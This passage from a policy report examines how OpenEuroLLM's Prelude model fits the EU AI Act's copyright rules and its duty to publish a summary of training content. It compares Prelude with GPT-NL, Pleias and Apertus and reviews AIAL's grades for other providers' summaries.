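OpenEuroLLM has released most of Prelude's training data under Apache 2.0. Both exceptions allow copying for analysis, but neither gives a right to share the copies. The licence does not supply that right, because the consortium can license only the rights it holds. Those cover its own scripts and its selection of texts, but not a journalist's article inside the dataset.

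HPLT's makers spent €6 million turning web crawls into 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages, but it is also unclear whether they may share the result. Article 3 allows researchers to keep copies for verifying results. One unnamed interviewee had hoped this would justify publishing data so that others could repeat the work, but lawyers considered the clause too weak.

Some countries allow limited sharing. German law, for example, lets researchers share copies with a defined group for joint non-commercial research. That could help consortium members work together, but it does not let them offer the copies for public download.

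Controlled access would be safer. The catalogue of candidate datasets that Oepen and colleagues describe is stored on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, where every user can read it. It takes up some 110 terabytes when compressed. This kind of access fits Article 3's requirement of secure storage better than an open download, but it would prevent most outsiders from examining the data. The consortium could instead publish a list of sources and the code for rebuilding the mix. It would then distribute no protected text, but nobody could repeat the training if one of the original datasets went offline.

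The law thus puts an open developer at a disadvantage. A company that trains on the same pages but keeps the data secret does not face a claim for distributing it, and rightsholders will find it harder to prove that it contains their works. OpenEuroLLM takes on both risks by publishing its training data.

### Two ways to avoid the problem

The French company Pleias trains its models only on openly licensed and public-domain text, which it has collected in a dataset called Common Corpus. The company regards this as protection against changes in the law. The approach also saves Pleias the work of checking opt-outs, and the licences allow the company to publish the data.

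Limiting training data to permissively licensed or out-of-copyright text makes the collection smaller and less varied. *Common Corpus* contains about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the number used to train Prelude. Van Oort and colleagues report that its Dutch portion has around 8 billion tokens, mostly from texts about 140 years old. Web data cannot easily fill such gaps because most of it lacks the information needed to tell whether its licence is permissive, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). Pleias accepts that its models are less capable than proprietary ones.

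GPT-NL, a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO, also uses text licensed from publishers and other copyright owners, who receive a share of the revenue. Its public dataset contains about 520 billion tokens, including 36 billion Dutch tokens found in no other training dataset. The team took pages from Common Crawl only if they carried a suitable open licence, and checked by hand for licences that applied only to an image or icon. The team left out Wikipedia because its licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms, and a court might treat the model as an adaptation.

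Van Oort and colleagues argue that explicit consent immediately satisfies Article 53(1)(c). Consent does resolve the opt-outs for those works, but a provider must still have a copyright policy. The licensed data is not public, and GPT-NL is not fully open. Researchers can use the model for free, while commercial users must pay, partly to fund further development. These terms would disqualify GPT-NL from the open-source exemption that Prelude appears to have.

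Neither approach would have given OpenEuroLLM 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. Licensing is also slow. Slovenia's GAMS project negotiated for two years before the national library agreed to provide protected works. OpenEuroLLM could still use these sources for languages where a few billion good tokens make a difference, but a model of Prelude's size and range needs web crawls.

### Prelude's copyright policy

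OpenEuroLLM does not appear to have published a copyright policy for Prelude. The release notice links to the model, data, code, logs and test results, but not to a policy. OpenEuroLLM's page for the early checkpoints names the software licence but does not cover copyright in the training data. Cornelißen, who consulted the final model card, reports that the public summary accompanies it but does not mention a copyright policy.

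The lack of a published copyright policy is not in itself a breach, and even the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of theirs. The consortium may well have an internal document that it could show the AI Office. But without a public version, rightsholders have to learn about OpenEuroLLM's reliance on Article 3 and its treatment of robots.txt from a third party's interview study. The release notice also doesn't name a contact for copyright complaints.

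## Publishing what the model was trained on

A provider may keep its copyright policy private, but it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 53(1)(d) requires this summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office. The European Commission published the template in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses.

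The summary should help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright owners who want to know what data a developer used. The Commission also expects it to be useful to people whose personal data may be in the training set, companies checking whether the data is diverse enough for their product, and researchers. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed".

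### What the template asks for

The template starts with general information. The provider gives its name and contact details, identifies the model and states when it placed the model on the EU market. If the model is a modified version of an existing GPAI model, the provider also names the original.

The provider then describes the data as a whole. For text, it ticks one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It describes the types of content (such as news, fiction or source code) and the languages, and gives the latest date on which it obtained data.

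The longest part of the template covers sources, and the amount of detail depends on how the provider obtained the data:

- **Public datasets compiled by others:** The provider names and links to each "large" dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of that type used in training. It can describe the others in general terms.
- **Private datasets:** For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that it has such licences and for which types of data. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
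- **Pages crawled by or for the provider:** The provider names its crawlers, describes how they behave and gives the collection period. It also lists the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- **User data:** The provider states whether it trained on conversations with its model or on data from its other services.
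- **Synthetic data made by or for the provider:** The provider names the GPAI model that generated the data, or describes the model if it is not on the market.
- **Other sources:** These include scanned books and labels written by people.

In the final part, on data processing, the provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes how it, or the makers of the datasets it used, respected opt-outs. It also describes its measures for removing illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, which may include keyword lists or classifiers. Filtering done only to make the model more capable does not count as one of these measures.

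### What the template leaves out

A provider does not have to list individual works or web pages, or reveal the proportions of its sources. A novelist can therefore learn that a developer used a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, but not whether her novel was in it. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask about a domain missing from the published list.

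These limits partly protect trade secrets. That reason hardly applies to OpenEuroLLM, which has promised to publish its data. The project can add more information in the template's optional fields.

The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the market. It should post the summary in a clearly visible place on its official website and alongside the model wherever it distributes it. If the provider trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and request corrections.

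### Working through the template for Prelude

Cornelißen reports that the public summary accompanies Prelude's model card on Hugging Face. If so, OpenEuroLLM published it on time and in one of the right places. The release notice on the project's website links to the model card but not separately to a summary.

OpenEuroLLM's other public statements already supply most of the facts that the template asks for:

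| Template field | Public facts about Prelude |
|---|---|
| Provider | OpenEuroLLM, with no legal entity named in the release notice |
| Original model, if modified | None; the consortium trained the weights itself |
| Type and size of data | Text, about 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest data | Knowledge cutoff at the end of 2025 |
| Languages | 35 or 36 |
| Public datasets | DCLM, Nemotron-CC, FinePDFs, HPLT 3.0, Starcoder, Olmo-mix, MegaMath, FineMath |
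| Private datasets and user data | None mentioned in the release notice |
| Provider's own crawling | None; the consortium uses existing crawls |
| Synthetic data | MultiSynt/MT |
| Opt-outs | Mainly Common Crawl's respect for robots.txt, plus the removal of some domains from HPLT |
| Illegal content | No measures described in the release notice |

OpenEuroLLM's page for the early checkpoints gives 1,192,093 training steps of 8,388,608 tokens each, which is about 877,000 tokens more than 10 trillion. That total is almost exactly on the boundary between two of the template's size ranges. But the template asks for the size of the data before training, so any text that the model read twice should count only once. The template also has a line for an approximate figure, which would be more informative than either range.

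OpenEuroLLM's release notice gives the number of languages as 35, while its project page gives 36 and states that they include all official and co-official EU languages. The page for the early checkpoints also gives 36, but lists 41 language codes in the data because some languages have several variants, such as the two written forms of Norwegian. The notice may have left out English, which is one of the 36, but OpenEuroLLM does not explain the difference.

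The pages also differ on the share of English. On the project page, English makes up about 80 percent and other languages the rest. In the release notice and on the page for the early checkpoints, the 80 percent covers English, mathematics and code together. The combined figure is more plausible, since the project page's version leaves no room for the mathematics and code also listed there. If it is right, the other languages share about 2 trillion tokens, an average of less than 60 billion each.

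Among the public datasets, DCLM and Nemotron-CC consist mainly of English web text, and HPLT 3.0 covers many languages. FinePDFs contains text from PDF documents, Starcoder contains program code, and MegaMath and FineMath contain mathematics. Olmo-mix is a mixture assembled for the open Olmo models. If nearly all of Prelude's 10 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the 3 percent threshold above which OpenEuroLLM must name a dataset would be about 300 billion tokens. Its list may therefore already go further than the template requires.

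However, Prelude's summary can probably omit the list of domains, which many publishers would find the most useful part. The Commission asks for that list only if the provider crawled the web itself or had someone else do it. It treats a ready-made crawl such as Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a provider can train on billions of pages from one without naming the websites they came from.

Whether HPLT counts as a public dataset is less clear, because that category covers collections compiled by a third party and some consortium members helped make HPLT. If the AI Office regarded HPLT as the provider's own compilation, OpenEuroLLM would have to list HPLT's largest domains.

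OpenEuroLLM (2025) describes the machine translation work in MultiSynt/MT as a joint subproject with the team behind EuroLLM, another European language model. The translations are therefore synthetic data that the provider helped to create, so the summary should name the AI model that produced them. If OpenEuroLLM listed MultiSynt/MT as an ordinary public dataset, it could leave out the translation model, even though that model's mistakes may have passed into Prelude.

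The translations may be a large part of what Prelude learned about smaller languages. The MultiSynt team generated trillions of tokens in an initial six-month project, according to EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt multilingual synthetic pre-training dataset creation and performance evaluation*. Prelude's training data has only about 2 trillion tokens in languages other than English. A company that wants to use Prelude in Latvian might reasonably ask how much of the Latvian text a person wrote, but the template does not require the provider to disclose this.

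Nemotron-CC also contains synthetic text. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* describes the dataset's high-quality portion as a mix of real and synthetic data. OpenEuroLLM does not have to name the models that generated the text, because others compiled the dataset.

### What outsiders can check with the data itself

OpenEuroLLM has published far more than a summary. It has released the code, logs, data for the main training phase, and checkpoints from different stages. Its data repository also lists the number of tokens per language, which should resolve the discrepancies between its web pages.

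A newspaper can search the published data for its own articles, including copies reposted on other sites, which a list of domains would not reveal. Researchers can search for personal data, measure how much of the text in each language is translated, and compare the sources with robots.txt files to look for missed opt-outs.

Outsiders can also use the data to test some of OpenEuroLLM's performance claims. Cornelißen notes that the consortium has not explicitly checked its German benchmarks for overlap with the training data. If the test questions were in that data, a good score might partly reflect memorization. Anyone with enough computing power can now search the data for those questions.

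Researchers can also use the checkpoints to estimate when the model learned something. OpenEuroLLM saved one every 2,400 training steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. If Prelude repeats a paragraph from a newspaper, a researcher can give the paragraph's opening words to earlier checkpoints and find roughly when the model began to complete it. Establishing the cause would still take controlled experiments, as GeekRadar points out.

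The data for annealing, the final 20 percent of training (about 2 trillion tokens), was not ready at launch. Researchers can compare the model before and after annealing, but they cannot repeat the full training run or rule out that the missing data included a particular article. The notice's description of the release as "fully open, end to end" was therefore premature. The project's first dataset release, due on 31 July 2026, was also still incomplete four months later.

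The AI Act does not require anyone to publish the data itself, but it does require a public summary, due at release, that covers every stage of training. OpenEuroLLM therefore had to describe the annealing data in the summary even though the files were not ready. But under the 3 percent rule, a dataset used only for annealing could supply up to about 15 percent of that phase, or 300 billion tokens, without the provider having to name it.

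### Why the data does not replace the summary

OpenEuroLLM would have to publish a summary even if it published all its training data, because the Act makes no exception for open datasets. The summary would also be useful alongside the data, since few writers have the storage and technical skill to search trillions of tokens, whereas anyone can read a few pages.

The data does not include some of the required information, such as whom to contact, which opt-out signals the consortium respected and how it looked for illegal material. A summary also gives the AI Office a statement to hold the provider to.

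The post-trained version that OpenEuroLLM has announced will need its own entry. If its training adds new data, OpenEuroLLM can publish a separate summary of the additions and link to the base model's summary. Readers may learn more about the model's behaviour from the new summary than from the base model's, since developers often teach chatbots how to respond using other AI models' answers.

### How other providers' summaries have scored

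The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, looks for public summaries and grades them separately for transparency and usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) defines transparency as whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness as whether readers can find the summary, understand it and act on it.

The researchers break these qualities into 242 questions about the document and its fields. For example, one question asks whether the provider gives its name, and another whether that name leads to an individual organisation. Writing "OpenEuroLLM" would satisfy the first but could fail the second. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much they think a missing or poor answer matters. They add up the weighted answers and convert the total into a percentage of the maximum. An A+ requires at least 95 percent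 and a C at least 50, while anything below 25 is an F.

The number of summaries has grown quickly. As of March 2026, leading developers had not published any, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press). By the start of enforcement in August, AIAL had found 39. Its tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries, of which 64 have grades. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which AIAL could not find one. Some of the grades are:

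| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Prelude has no grade and is on none of AIAL's lists, which is unsurprising so soon after its release.

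AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that the main failings were basic. Many summaries were hard to find, and some did not make clear which models they covered. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without specifying the version, so readers could not tell which pages it contained. No provider listed the domains it crawled. Some used vague wording, such as saying that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves open whether they did.

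AIAL concludes that most providers are trying to tick boxes instead of complying. That is a judgement about motives, and a low grade is not a legal finding. The researchers also chose the scoring weights themselves, as they acknowledge. More seriously, they generally assume the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. Outsiders can do little else with a closed model, but they could compare Prelude's summary with the published data.

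### Apertus as a comparison

Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is a useful comparison because it and Prelude both use versions of DCLM, Nemotron-CC, FinePDFs, MegaMath and FineMath. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the training data for Apertus 1.5 in eight pages, covering 17 trillion tokens of text as well as images and audio.

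The institute links to its main datasets and describes their contents and licences. It specifies version 2.1 of Nemotron-CC, whereas OpenEuroLLM's release notice gives no version. Without the version number, a publisher may search the wrong collection.

The biggest difference is in the handling of opt-outs. The institute removed pages from sites that had blocked at least one common AI crawler by January 2025, including pages from crawls going back to 2013. This filter would remove pages from a newspaper that had blocked OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's, whereas relying on Common Crawl to exclude opted-out sites would leave them in. The institute also describes a training method in which the model is not trained to predict one token in fifty, on average, which makes it harder for the model to memorise long passages.

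In the Apertus summary, the institute ticked "yes" for both crawling and synthetic data but omitted the fields that should follow, including the names of the crawlers, the main domains and the models that generated the data. AIAL still gave the summary a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A high grade would therefore not by itself prove that OpenEuroLLM had completed every required field and met its duty.

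### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has begun asking providers about these duties. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

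Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv, adds that the copyright requests cover the public summaries. Such requests are a preliminary step and do not mean the Commission has found a breach. These requests went out more than three months before Prelude's official release, so they cannot have tested the summary for the finished model.
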